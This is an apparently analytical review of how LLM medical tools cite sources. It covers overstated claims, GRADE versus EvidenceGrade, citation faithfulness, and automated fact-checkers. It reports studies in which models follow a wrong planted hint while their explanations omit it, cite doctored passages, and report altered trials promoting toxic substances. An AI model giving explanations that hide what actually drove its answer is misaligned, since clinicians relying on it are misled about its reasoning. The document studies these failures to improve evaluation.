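| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos in 2019 | There are nine now |
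| Number | One Ebola case typically infects about 1.5 to 2.0 others | The figure is 2.0 |

To test whether an evaluator notices the difference, Wang and colleagues built ForceBench, a set of pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage *e*, but one is calibrated and the other is slightly too strong. A good evaluator should give the calibrated claim the higher score:

score(*e*, calibrated claim) > score(*e*, overstated claim)

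Anything else, including a tie, counts as a violation. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs. After settling disagreements and removing unsuitable items, the team used 198 pairs for its main results.

Four LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) then scored every claim. When asked whether the passage supported the claim, the judges violated the ordering on 47.2% of pairs. When asked whether the passage justified the claim at its full strength, they did so on 24.5%. A shorter prompt that left out the five dimensions gave the same 24.5%, so the improvement did not depend on including them. A prompt with irrelevant criteria, such as writing clarity, gave 50.9%. Anyone who uses an LLM judge to check clinical citations should therefore ask explicitly whether the passage justifies the claim at its full strength.

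The published numbers also show how the judges failed. Under the stricter prompt, each claim scored 1 or 0, so the difference within a pair was 1 (correct order), 0 (a tie) or −1 (reversed order). The judges ordered 75.5% of pairs correctly, and the average difference was 0.754. Each reversed pair would pull the average below the success rate, so there can have been only about one reversal in 792 judgements. When the judges failed, they almost always gave both claims the same label, so they either accepted an overstatement or rejected a claim that the source justified.

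These rates come from deliberately difficult pairs, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as the share of real answers that overstate their sources. A claim can also be true when the cited source doesn't support it. Doctors have strong evidence from other sources that valproate harms unborn children, but the wording of this source doesn't establish it. A clinician who finds such a mismatch has less reason to believe the claim and needs to look for other evidence.

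Changes from association to cause were the easiest for the ForceBench judges, probably because they show in the wording. Study design is harder to judge. Suppose 8 of 20 wounds heal within 14 days of a new treatment, in a study with no comparison group. However carefully the result is worded, it doesn't show how many wounds would have healed anyway. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) used cases like this one to test whether LLMs can judge if trial evidence supports a causal claim. Average accuracy was 49%, and the best result, from a Gemini model, was 77%. Yet nearly all the models scored at least 95% on separate questions about the background knowledge required. The errors apparently came from failing to apply the rule that a causal claim needs a comparison, rather than from not having learned it. Those models are now over a year old. The ForceBench judges are newer, but ForceBench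 mostly tests wording, so it is weak evidence of whether newer models judge study design better.

Cancer genetics laboratories sort gene variants into tiers by the strength of the evidence that a variant should guide treatment. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 systematically put variants in tiers that were too high. An oncologist who relied on those tiers could mistake an early finding for an established reason to choose a drug.

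### Results from a different population

One ForceBench pair concerns convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs emergency treatment. A trial in children found that levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin as a second-line drug. The overstated version applies this result to all patients with the condition. It has the drug, the disease and the finding right, but a doctor reading it while treating a 70-year-old after a stroke would not learn that the trial included only children.

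A verifier can read a study's numbers correctly and still apply them to the wrong people. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that verify medical claims, treats this as a separate mistake from misreading a result. Its test cases change one feature of the evidence at a time to distinguish the two errors.

Applying a result to a different population is often reasonable, because many trials exclude very old patients and those with several diseases, and doctors still have to treat them. But the answer should make the extrapolation visible. If the patient is an adult, it should say "A trial in children found that levetiracetam had no advantage over phenytoin" rather than "Levetiracetam has no advantage over phenytoin", so that the doctor can decide whether the result is likely to carry over to adults.

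A clinician can check the main features, such as age and diagnosis, against the abstract in a minute or so. Other differences take longer to find. For example, a trial may have excluded people with poor kidney function without the abstract mentioning it. The two benchmarks show that software can confuse populations, but neither measures how often this happens in everyday use when answers cite sources.

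### Contrary and newer evidence left out

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* also includes a case about vitamin D and falls. In the initial evidence, people who took vitamin D with calcium had fewer falls. In a further trial, people given one high dose a year had more falls. An answer that cites only the initial evidence for the claim that vitamin D reduces falls has a real, relevant and supportive source. But a clinician who reads it might choose a yearly dose for a patient who forgets daily tablets, and the yearly dose increased falls.

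The design of the search can produce this kind of omission. Searches based on cosine similarity rank a passage highly when it resembles the question or claim. Sahoo (2025) described an "entailment trap", in which such searches favour passages that agree with a claim and miss those that refute it. For example, if one paper reports that a blood marker is correlated with a disease and another finds no association after adjusting for other factors, a standard search tends to rank the first too high and ignore the second. Sahoo was taking part in a 2025 exercise in which teams had to find both supporting and contradicting PubMed papers for a given sentence, so researchers have at least begun to treat contrary evidence as something a system must search for separately.

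A real, relevant source can mislead when the answer leaves out newer evidence. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) gives the example of an answer that cites projected statistics from a decades-old source, although current figures exist. The answer may report the projection exactly, but a reader who doesn't look at the date will take it for a current figure.

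Adding citations may not fix a one-sided answer, because they may all report the same trial. Researchers often publish several papers from one trial, covering the main result, longer follow-up and particular groups of patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* found that LLM verifiers give too much credit to further reports of the same trial, even when they recognise that the reports belong together.

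Few studies measure omitted evidence, because an evaluator can check support with only the answer and its sources but must know what the answer should have contained to detect an omission. *From Mutation to Medication* solves this problem for one area by using curated records of which mutations make cancers resistant to which drugs, and it found LLMs endorsing drugs despite recorded resistance. Even then, the apparent failure rate depends partly on which records the evaluator uses as the reference.

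A more general test could start from recent systematic reviews, which aim to collect every relevant study on a question. Suppose a review includes ten trials of a treatment, three of which found serious harm, and an answer cites four that found a benefit. All four citations could support the answer's claims, even though it omits the three trials that found harm. A short answer doesn't need to cite every trial, so the evaluator would also have to judge which omissions change the conclusion. No one appears to have published how often a clinical tool in everyday use makes such omissions. SourceCheckup and similar methods cannot measure this, because they check only the sources that the answer cites.

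### GRADE and the step to a recommendation

Medicine already has a method, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), for dealing with bodies of evidence and not just single papers. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) describes it as the most widely adopted tool for grading the quality of evidence. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal group of researchers began work on it in 2000 because they were dissatisfied with earlier grading systems.

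A panel that uses GRADE first defines the question: which patients, which treatment, which alternative and which outcomes. It then takes the evidence for each outcome, normally from a systematic review, and rates the certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. For a question about treatment, randomised trials usually start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then lower the certainty for any of five reasons:

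- flaws in how researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that conflict without explanation (inconsistency)
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question (indirectness)
- too few patients or events for a precise estimate (imprecision)
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished (publication bias)

They can also raise the certainty of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large. Several of the failures described above involve items on this list. Applying the results of a trial in children to adults is a form of indirectness, and leaving out a contradictory trial hides inconsistency.

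Each rating applies to one outcome, so a treatment can have several ratings. The evidence that a drug prevents strokes may be of high certainty while the evidence about its rare harms is of low certainty. Panels list these ratings in a summary of findings table, along with the size of each benefit and harm in relative and absolute terms, as HIFA's *BMJ* (2025) explains in its notes on a series of articles about GRADE.

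The panel then moves from evidence to a recommendation by weighing benefits against harms and considering how much patients value each outcome, costs, and whether people can get the treatment. It grades the recommendation as strong or weak (GRADE also calls weak recommendations "conditional"), which is a separate judgement from how certain the evidence is.

A simple example shows why they differ. Imagine a drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 15 major bleeds among every 1,000 patients each year, and suppose that everyone trusts both numbers. If a patient considers a stroke to be *w* times as bad as a major bleed, the net benefit, measured in bleeds avoided, is

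net benefit = 20*w* − 15

For a patient who thinks a stroke is three times as bad (*w* = 3), the result is 45 and the drug is clearly worthwhile. At *w* = 0.75 the benefits and harms cancel out, and a patient with a lower *w* would be better off without the drug. The trial that produced the numbers 20 and 15 cannot supply *w* or show whether a hospital's money would do more good elsewhere. So when an AI system states that a patient "should" take a drug and cites one trial, the citation supports only part of the recommendation, even if the trial is excellent.

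*The evolution of GRADE (part 3)* argues that the first three versions of the GRADE framework gave no theoretical or empirical justification for including some criteria and leaving out others. GRADE ratings also depend on judgement, but the panel states its reasons, so a reader who disagrees can see where they differ.

### What EvidenceGrade grades

Formal ratings of this kind take a long time and exist for only a fraction of clinical questions. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which produces a grade in seconds. OpenEvidence (2026) claimed in its press release that the feature builds on GRADE and solves the problem of AI summaries glossing over differences in the quality of their sources. The company also said that the feature complements formal evidence reviews and is a starting point that would improve with feedback.

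Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* gives the chief executive's account of the method. Software first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, taking into account study design, agreement between sources, precision and how directly the evidence applies to the question. The grades have these meanings:

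| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, including observational evidence on a treatment question |
| C | Weaker designs such as narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with serious limitations |
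| D | Case reports, preclinical data or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

Accounts differ on what the letter grade applies to. TechTarget describes a grade for each paper, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes one grade for the evidence behind an answer. A single grade for the whole answer could hide a weak source among several strong ones.

EvidenceGrade's letters are not equivalent to GRADE ratings. GRADE raters work from a systematic collection of studies and rate each outcome separately, while EvidenceGrade works from the papers the search returned. If the search missed the trial of yearly vitamin D, that trial cannot lower the grade. Observational evidence on a treatment can earn a B, which stands for "moderate", although GRADE raters would usually start it at "low". A guideline can earn an A because its recommendation is strong, but strength is not a reliable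 sign of certainty. In GRADE, a panel may occasionally make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, for example when a disease is life-threatening and the treatment carries little risk.

A high grade also does not show that a paper supports the sentence beside it. ARISTOTLE was a large randomised trial and would presumably earn an A as evidence about apixaban. Its size and design would be the same if an answer mistakenly cited it for a claim about edoxaban. The relevance score might catch that mistake, or the use of a children's trial for an adult, but OpenEvidence's press release doesn't report how often it does. The company itself used the heading "Grading the Evidence, Not the Answers" in a later announcement about physicians' preferences.

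Other developers score the two properties separately. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use one measure for a source's authority, so that an original drug label counts for more than a database that copies from it, and another for whether the citation is grounded in the reference evidence. Their system scored 0.918 on authority, which they calculated from a fixed weight for each type of source, and 0.887 on grounding. Separate scores let a reader see when an authoritative source is cited for a claim it doesn't support.

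No independent test of EvidenceGrade appears to have been published. The systematic review of early OpenEvidence evaluations covers studies up to January 2026, before the feature existed. Independence has been an issue in other evaluations of the company's products. According to TechTarget, a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 found that general-purpose models could outperform OpenEvidence on several medical benchmarks, and OpenEvidence accused the researchers of a conflict of interest. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence first, but STAT reported that the company had supplied the data, paid the survey respondents and helped plan the data collection without disclosing its involvement.

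The GRADE Working Group is developing its own automated tool, GRADErater. *AI enabled GRADE* (2026) lists compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency and human oversight among its principles. iatroX, a competitor of OpenEvidence, proposes in *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* that reviewers with GRADE training work through the same questions as EvidenceGrade and compare results. That would test whether the letter grades match expert ratings of the evidence. A tester could check whether the grades can also be used to spot a bad citation by keeping the same paper, changing the drug or age group in the question, and seeing whether the grade falls.

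## Whether the cited evidence produced the answer

In the apixaban example, a clinician who read the drug label could see that the recommended dose was wrong, but could not tell whether the label had contributed to the mistake. Readers face the same uncertainty when an answer is right. Standard medical facts appear many times in an LLM's training text, so the model can often write a correct sentence without using the passage that the software retrieved. If the software cites that passage anyway, the citation misleads the reader about where the answer came from, even though it accurately reflects what the source contains.

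### Support and influence

For the 82-year-old patient in that example, the label gives a dose of 5 mg twice daily. A system that cites the label could reach its recommendation in four ways:

| | The label influenced the answer | The label did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The label supports the answer** | The LLM reads the two-of-three rule, applies it and recommends 5 mg | The LLM recommends 5 mg because that is the usual dose in its training text, and the software attaches the label |
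| **The label does not support the answer** | The LLM reads the age criterion, misses the need for a second one and recommends 2.5 mg | The LLM has learned a loose link between old age and lower doses, recommends 2.5 mg, and the software attaches the label |

A clinician who opens the label can find out which row an answer belongs in, but can't tell which column, because the two answers in each row could be identical on the screen.

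*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. A post-rationalised citation fails the third condition because the model answers from memory (the patterns it learned in training) and then finds a document that agrees. Because the definition requires support, it also excludes a source that the model used but misread. It is clearer to treat support separately and use "faithfulness" for the causal condition alone.

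If a separate search finds the sources after the LLM has written its answer, the citations are necessarily post-rationalised. If the LLM reads the passages first and writes its own citation markers, the passages may have influenced the answer, but nothing guarantees that they did.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested a system in which the LLM reads the passages before answering. They gave Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, 1,444 questions from real users that Wikipedia can answer, with five short passages for each question.

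In one test, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. This time the model cited the Nixon passage alongside the two genuine ones, although the added name doesn't show that Weathers played the part.

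The model's answers often changed when the passages did, so Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which the original phrase reappeared in the answer. When they had planted that phrase in a passage from an unrelated question, the model cited the passage in 116 of 936 runs (12%). It did so in 273 of 476 runs (57%) when it had previously judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and in 290 of 525 runs (55%) when it had previously cited the passage for something else.

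The paper's abstract presents the highest of these results as a finding that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the 57% is a share of planted passages, which the researchers chose to induce the model to cite them. The share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be much lower or higher. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have taken the name from the two genuine passages and then added a third citation because the words matched. That would be a serious fault, but different from answering first and looking for support afterwards.

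Some doctored passages may have supported the answer. For example, a passage about the *Rocky* films that ends with "Carl Weathers" gives a strong clue. To check, the researchers gave the model only the doctored passage, and it reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% with the passages it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most doctored passages did not contain the claim. The low rate even with the genuine passages shows that the answers were unstable, which makes any test based on repeated runs harder to interpret.

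The 57% figure is not a reliable estimate for clinical products, because it comes from one older model answering trivia questions, but the underlying weakness could well matter in medicine. A search about apixaban can return many passages containing "2.5 mg twice daily", including ones about hip replacement, and a model that cites by matching words could pick any of them. A model's memory is also likely to be strongest for long-established treatments and weakest for new drugs, so the rate of post-rationalised citations probably varies with the question. Wallat and colleagues suggest that systems should list "model memory" as a source when an answer comes from it. That label would be a useful prompt for clinicians to look the fact up.

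### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A more direct way to test influence is to remove the evidence and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that highlight the text behind their predictions, defined two scores for this. Let *x* be the full input, *r* the cited evidence, and *m* the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then

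comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "5 mg" when it has the question and all the retrieved passages. The probability falls to 0.30 without the label passage and is 0.88 with the label passage as the only evidence. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the label had a large influence on the answer. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, so the label was almost enough by itself to produce the original probability.

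With these formulas, good evidence has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. Other papers reverse the subtraction or rescale the result so that a higher sufficiency score is better. A reader who compares figures from two papers without checking the formulas may rank the systems backwards. If a chatbot writes free text, an auditor usually has no probability to use and would have to run the question many times and count how often each dose appears.

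One of ERASER's datasets shows why removal tests are necessary. It consists of reports of randomised trials in which annotators marked the text that shows a treatment's effect. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in each report by a neural network's attention weights, which are often taken as a sign of what a network relies on. The ranking matched the annotators' markings far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match), but removing the top-ranked words changed the network's predictions no more than removing random ones. The network was small and predicted poorly, so the result is weak evidence about current LLMs. Still, it shows that highlighted evidence can look right to an expert and have almost no effect on the output.

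#### When two findings each suffice

Removal tests can also miss evidence that matters. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is contraindicated in severe kidney failure and in metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. Either is enough to rule the drug out. Suppose a patient has both, and two systems advise against metformin with these probabilities:

| Findings left in the record | System A | System B |
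|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kidney failure only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Acidosis only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.95 |

System A advises against metformin if the record contains kidney failure or acidosis, while System B advises against it whatever the record contains. If an auditor removes only one of these findings, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 for both systems, so neither finding appears to affect either system's answer. If the auditor removes both, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for System A and still 0 for System B.

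With two findings, testing the removal of both together takes one extra run. With ten, there are 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, so an auditor has to choose which to test.

This redundancy is common in the medical literature. A drug label, a guideline and a review may all give the same dose, so removing any one of them often does not change the answer. The model may also have memorized the dose, which an auditor cannot delete. A comprehensiveness score of zero therefore shows that the model could give the same answer without the passage, but not whether it used the passage when it was available.

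Altering a passage can reveal more than removing it. If an auditor changes the label's age threshold from 80 to 85 and the recommendation for an 82-year-old changes to match, the model must be using the label. If the recommendation stays the same, the model probably gave more weight to its memory or another passage. The HEG-TKG developers ran this kind of test when they inserted false statements. The developers of Decision2Care, a clinical system built from parts that a person can inspect, ran removal tests on it.

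### Explanations that leave out the cause

A clinical answer may also cite findings from the case, as when a model lists symptoms as the reasons for its diagnosis. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations are faithful in three closed models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions like those in US medical licensing exams.

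In the first experiment, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to quote the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. They call this removing reasoning steps, but they removed the finding behind each step. In a second experiment, they added a hint to the question, such as "the correct answer is option B", and recorded whether the model's explanation mentioned it.

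| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Correct answers without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct answers with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong answer in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Redundant clues in the questions explain the low figures for removal at least as well as Afolabi and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the stated reasons often did not drive the answers. In their own example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. They redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, which described several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them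 could lose one and still answer correctly.

They also found that removing findings corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones (31% against 5% for ChatGPT-5). But ChatGPT-5 had answered only eight questions wrong, so an average removal corrected two or three answers and spoiled between four and five. Accuracy fell for all three models, so the removed findings were useful overall. The researchers treat the result as likely evidence of unfaithfulness, not proof, partly because the redaction marks may have confused the models.

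The hints are much stronger evidence. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points when the hint was wrong, so the hint clearly caused most of the errors. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini still gave short medical explanations, with no detected mention of the hint. The program that checked for mentions searched for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle acknowledgements, but it is unlikely to have missed enough to change this finding. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, which made those explanations more honest, but those answers were no safer because Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not it mentioned it.

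An explicit hint from the user is close to an instruction, so it is unsurprising that models trained to follow instructions comply. Clinical questions can also contain hints. A doctor may type "probably a migraine, what should I prescribe?", and the answer could then list real features of migraine but omit that the diagnosis came from the doctor's guess.

Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. In a third experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B. When the right answer to the next question was not B, the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and no explanation mentioned position. The researchers conclude that position had minimal influence. However, Gemini answered 80% of questions correctly when the right answer was B and 97% when it was not. This is the opposite of the expected bias, but it suggests that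 the order of the options still made some difference.

#### What readers can judge

The researchers also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum from 1 to 5. Physicians saw clear differences in medical accuracy, with average ratings of 4.03 for ChatGPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. Their ratings for completeness varied more, from 4.19 for ChatGPT-5 to 2.98 for Gemini. Lay readers trusted all three about equally (3.98, 3.91 and 3.83). They found Gemini the easiest to understand, though the physicians rated it least accurate.

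Laypeople's trust in an answer had little or no correlation with physicians' ratings of its accuracy for ChatGPT-5 (0.03) and Claude (0.12), and a moderate correlation for Gemini (0.47). These correlations are rough because the panels were small and their members agreed only moderately. Still, they give little reason to think that patients can tell an accurate answer from an inaccurate one by how trustworthy it seems.

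The paper presents the physicians' ratings partly as an assessment of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the finished answers. They could judge whether an explanation was accurate and logical, but they couldn't see what had caused it. A clinician who reads a cited answer at work can't see this either.

### Following a source into error

A model that relies closely on its sources will also follow bad ones. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 203 questions from systematic reviews, each paired with the trials that answer it. They replaced the real treatment throughout the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. This produced 809 altered cases, some of which presented heroin or mustard gas as a treatment. Nine models then had to state whether the outcome with the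 substituted treatment was higher, lower, no different or uncertain compared with the alternative.

Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered questions than for the originals. When given the altered trials, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment. In one case, the researchers replaced a method of starting HIV treatment quickly with the word "ladder". Llama 3.1 8B wrote that 80% of the ladder group had started treatment at 12 months, compared with 72% with standard care, and cited the article. The altered article supports that statement and the model clearly used it, so the citation passes both tests in the two-by-two table.

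Mo and colleagues also told the models to be sceptical and to choose "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible. For every model, replacing the real treatment raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. When the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of outputs gave no sign that anything was wrong, according to an LLM judge that agreed with human labels in 90% of a small sample. A search of 1,600 outputs found no refusals. Warning two small models about suspicious evidence made them slightly more cautious but did not solve the problem.

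The task makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. They had to report what a set of trials found, and a person who answered "higher" might also mean only that the trials reported a higher figure. Some of the models were small, and all are now old. But a clinical system that retrieves a fraudulent or retracted trial must likewise either report the evidence or question it, and these models seldom questioned it.

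GPT-4.1 did nearly the opposite in HEG-TKG, overriding most of the false statements in its evidence. HEG-TKG's developers had told the model to add its own clinical expertise, and each false statement was a small part of a large body of correct evidence, whereas in Mo and colleagues' cases all the evidence supported the same conclusion. How closely a model follows its sources therefore seems to depend on the instructions and the other evidence, as well as on the model. Overriding a source makes an answer less faithful to it, but a clinician would want that when the source is wrong. Training a system simply to follow its sources more closely would improve faithfulness but could make the system more dangerous when the search returns something false.

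### Does the cause matter if the answer is supported?

One can reasonably doubt that clinicians should care whether the cited evidence produced the answer. Doctors often remember a dose and then check the label, which justifies the dose even though it came from memory. On this view, the evidence for a claim justifies it, however someone came to make it. If the label gives 5 mg for this patient and the system recommends 5 mg, the clinician has the evidence they need.

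The opposing argument is that how a system reached its answer affects whether it will be right in the next case. For example, one system might dose apixaban by the label's two-of-three rule, while another gives the lower dose to everyone over 80. An auditor reviews 50 answers from each system on a ward where every patient is over 80 and weighs less than 60 kg. These patients all meet two criteria, so both systems always recommend 2.5 mg, and the label supports all 100 answers. The hospital then introduces the systems in a clinic where many patients over 80 are heavier and have normal kidneys. The first system still gives the right dose, but the second underdoses many of these patients.

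Whether the evidence produced the answer also matters when the evidence changes. If the FDA raised the age threshold from 80 to 85, a system that reads the label would change its recommendations as soon as the developer added the new version. A system that answers from memory might keep using 80 while citing the new label. An auditor who knew only that the cited evidence supported past answers could not predict which would happen.

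The first argument is largely right for a clinician who has checked the statement against the source and the patient. Knowing that the label caused the recommendation would then add almost nothing, and it would not make a bad source safer, as the altered trials show. The argument is weaker for a diagnosis, where the evidence may support several conclusions. If a doctor's own guess has steered the answer towards migraine, every cited symptom can be real while the answer leaves out a more dangerous cause of headache. The clinician then needs to look for evidence against the diagnosis, whether or not they know that the guess influenced the answer.

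The second argument establishes that an auditor needs to know what the system responds to, but not that its citations have to be faithful. The auditor in the apixaban example could change a test patient's weight from 55 kg to 71 kg and see whether the dose changes, without opening any citations. Faithful citations would help by showing the auditor where to look, but the auditor would still have to test whether they were faithful. DeYoung and colleagues similarly argue that the quality of highlighted evidence depends on its intended use.

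Clinicians don't check every statement. When they accept one unchecked, they are relying on the system's past performance. The auditor's tests address whether that performance will hold for the patient in front of them.

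## Programs that check citations automatically

Clinicians can't verify every statement, so developers have begun to use software to do it, mainly because it is faster. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes one that graded a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

Most checking programs split the text into individual claims, search for passages that bear on each claim, and have an LLM judge whether the passages support it. They then correct, flag or remove the unsupported claims.

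Three recent systems apply this plan to different material. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to medical questions against guidelines. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) checks LLMs' assessments of clinical trials against the trial reports. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own record.

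| | Atomic fact-checking | Retrieve-then-verify | VeriFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 215 questions, mostly about cancer | 97 randomised trials | 100 patients |
| Evidence for each fact | 7 passages | Up to 5 passages | 5 to 50 facts from the notes |
| Possible verdicts | True or false | Supported, contradicted, not found, out of scope | Supported, not supported, not addressed |
| Main judge | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
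| After the verdict | Rewrites false facts, then the answer | Reports a quotation and a reason | Reports a score and reasons |

### Where each step fails

Splitting an answer into separate claims can create an error or hide one. Suppose an answer correctly says that patients with atrial fibrillation should take 2.5 mg of apixaban if they meet two of the three criteria on the label. A careless split could yield "patients aged 80 or over should take 2.5 mg", which is false. If an answer wrongly says "the patient is 82 and should therefore take 2.5 mg", a program could split it into "the patient is 82" and "2.5 mg is a recommended dose of apixaban". Both claims are true, so checking them separately would miss the mistake of inferring the dose from age alone.

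VeriFact made a splitting error of this kind. According to one summary, several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, had shown no sign of several conditions, including orbital cellulitis (an infection around the eye). The LLM extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no orbital cellulitis, which makes no sense because a heart ultrasound cannot detect it.

Keeping sentences whole avoids this, but one sentence can contain both a supported claim and an unsupported one. Clinical notes also contain fragments, instructions and questions. In summaries written by doctors, 19.8% of sentences made no checkable claim, compared with 0.4% of the single facts that the LLM extracted. The quality of extraction also depends on the model. On *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes, Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 extracted fewer facts and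 did so inconsistently.

The program's search can miss the passage that matters. When Chung and colleagues raised the number of retrieved facts from five to 50, VeriFact's agreement with clinicians on single facts rose from 70.9% to 88.8%. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most their hardware could handle. Many of the "unsupported" verdicts in the smaller searches were therefore wrong because the search had missed evidence in the record. Other claims have no passage that could confirm them, such as an assessment's statement that a trial report doesn't mention who knew which treatment each patient received.

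Even when the search retrieves the right passage, the judge still has to compare the details. A similarity search scores passages giving 5 mg and 2.5 mg of the same drug nearly the same, so the judge may receive both and must determine which one applies. It may also need to convert units. If the record gives a creatinine of 106 µmol/L and the label's threshold is 1.5 mg/dL, the judge has to convert the creatinine to about 1.2 mg/dL to establish that it is below the threshold.

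Claims that the record only partly supports are even harder to check. VeriFact checked a claim that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. A nurse had recorded that he took the Ambien, but doctors had attributed the confusion to infection. When the program listed seven facts from the record in order of relevance, its judge labeled the claim "not supported". When it listed the same facts in chronological order, the judge labeled the claim "supported" and cited the nurse's note, which doesn't give a cause for the confusion. The order made little difference to the agreement rate across the whole dataset, but individual verdicts can change even when that rate is stable.

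In the final step, the program can flag a claim that fails the check, remove it, or correct it. Flagging leaves the decision to the clinician but takes time. Removal shortens the answer but can delete a true warning. Correction can replace a true fact with a false one. When Vladika and colleagues tested correction with GPT-4o on real tumour-board cases, it made 17% of the wrongly flagged facts false. With Llama 3 70B on simpler questions, the figure was 50%.

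### How much atomic fact-checking catches

Vladika and colleagues split each answer into about seven facts. For each one, GPT-4o read seven newly retrieved passages and answered "true" or "false". If it answered "false", it rewrote the fact and checked it again, up to three times, before rewriting the full answer. Human raters then assessed the verdicts and compared the answers before and after:

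| | Prostate cancer, used for tuning | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour-board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong facts caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Alarms that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers chose their prompts using those questions. On the other three sets, the program caught about half of the wrong facts and raised few false alarms. It improved more answers than it made worse in every set, so it was useful, but an answer that passed the check could easily still contain an error.

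The paper's abstract makes the results look better, reporting "up to a 50% overall answer improvement and an 80% hallucination detection rate". These figures come from different models and different questions. The 50% is for GPT-4o on the tumour-board cases, where one person rated the answers, supervised by the doctor who wrote the prompts. The 80% is for MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50% of hallucinations, depending on the set. These detection rates are unstable because at most 3% of the few hundred facts involved were hallucinations.

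Small models generally gained the most from fact-checking. On AMEGA, a benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, it raised the scores of all 16 models tested. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on modest hardware, gained the most, from 20.2 to 24.6. MedGemma 27B gained 2.4 points and GPT-4o gained 1.1. The gains in small models could matter to a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers, although the full process uses about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that determine cost) as writing the first answer.

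Human raters also compared seven models on the tuning questions. MedGemma did best, with 30% of its answers improved and 6% made worse. OpenBioLLM 70B is also a medical model, but 4% of its answers improved and 10% got worse, so medical training didn't guarantee a benefit.

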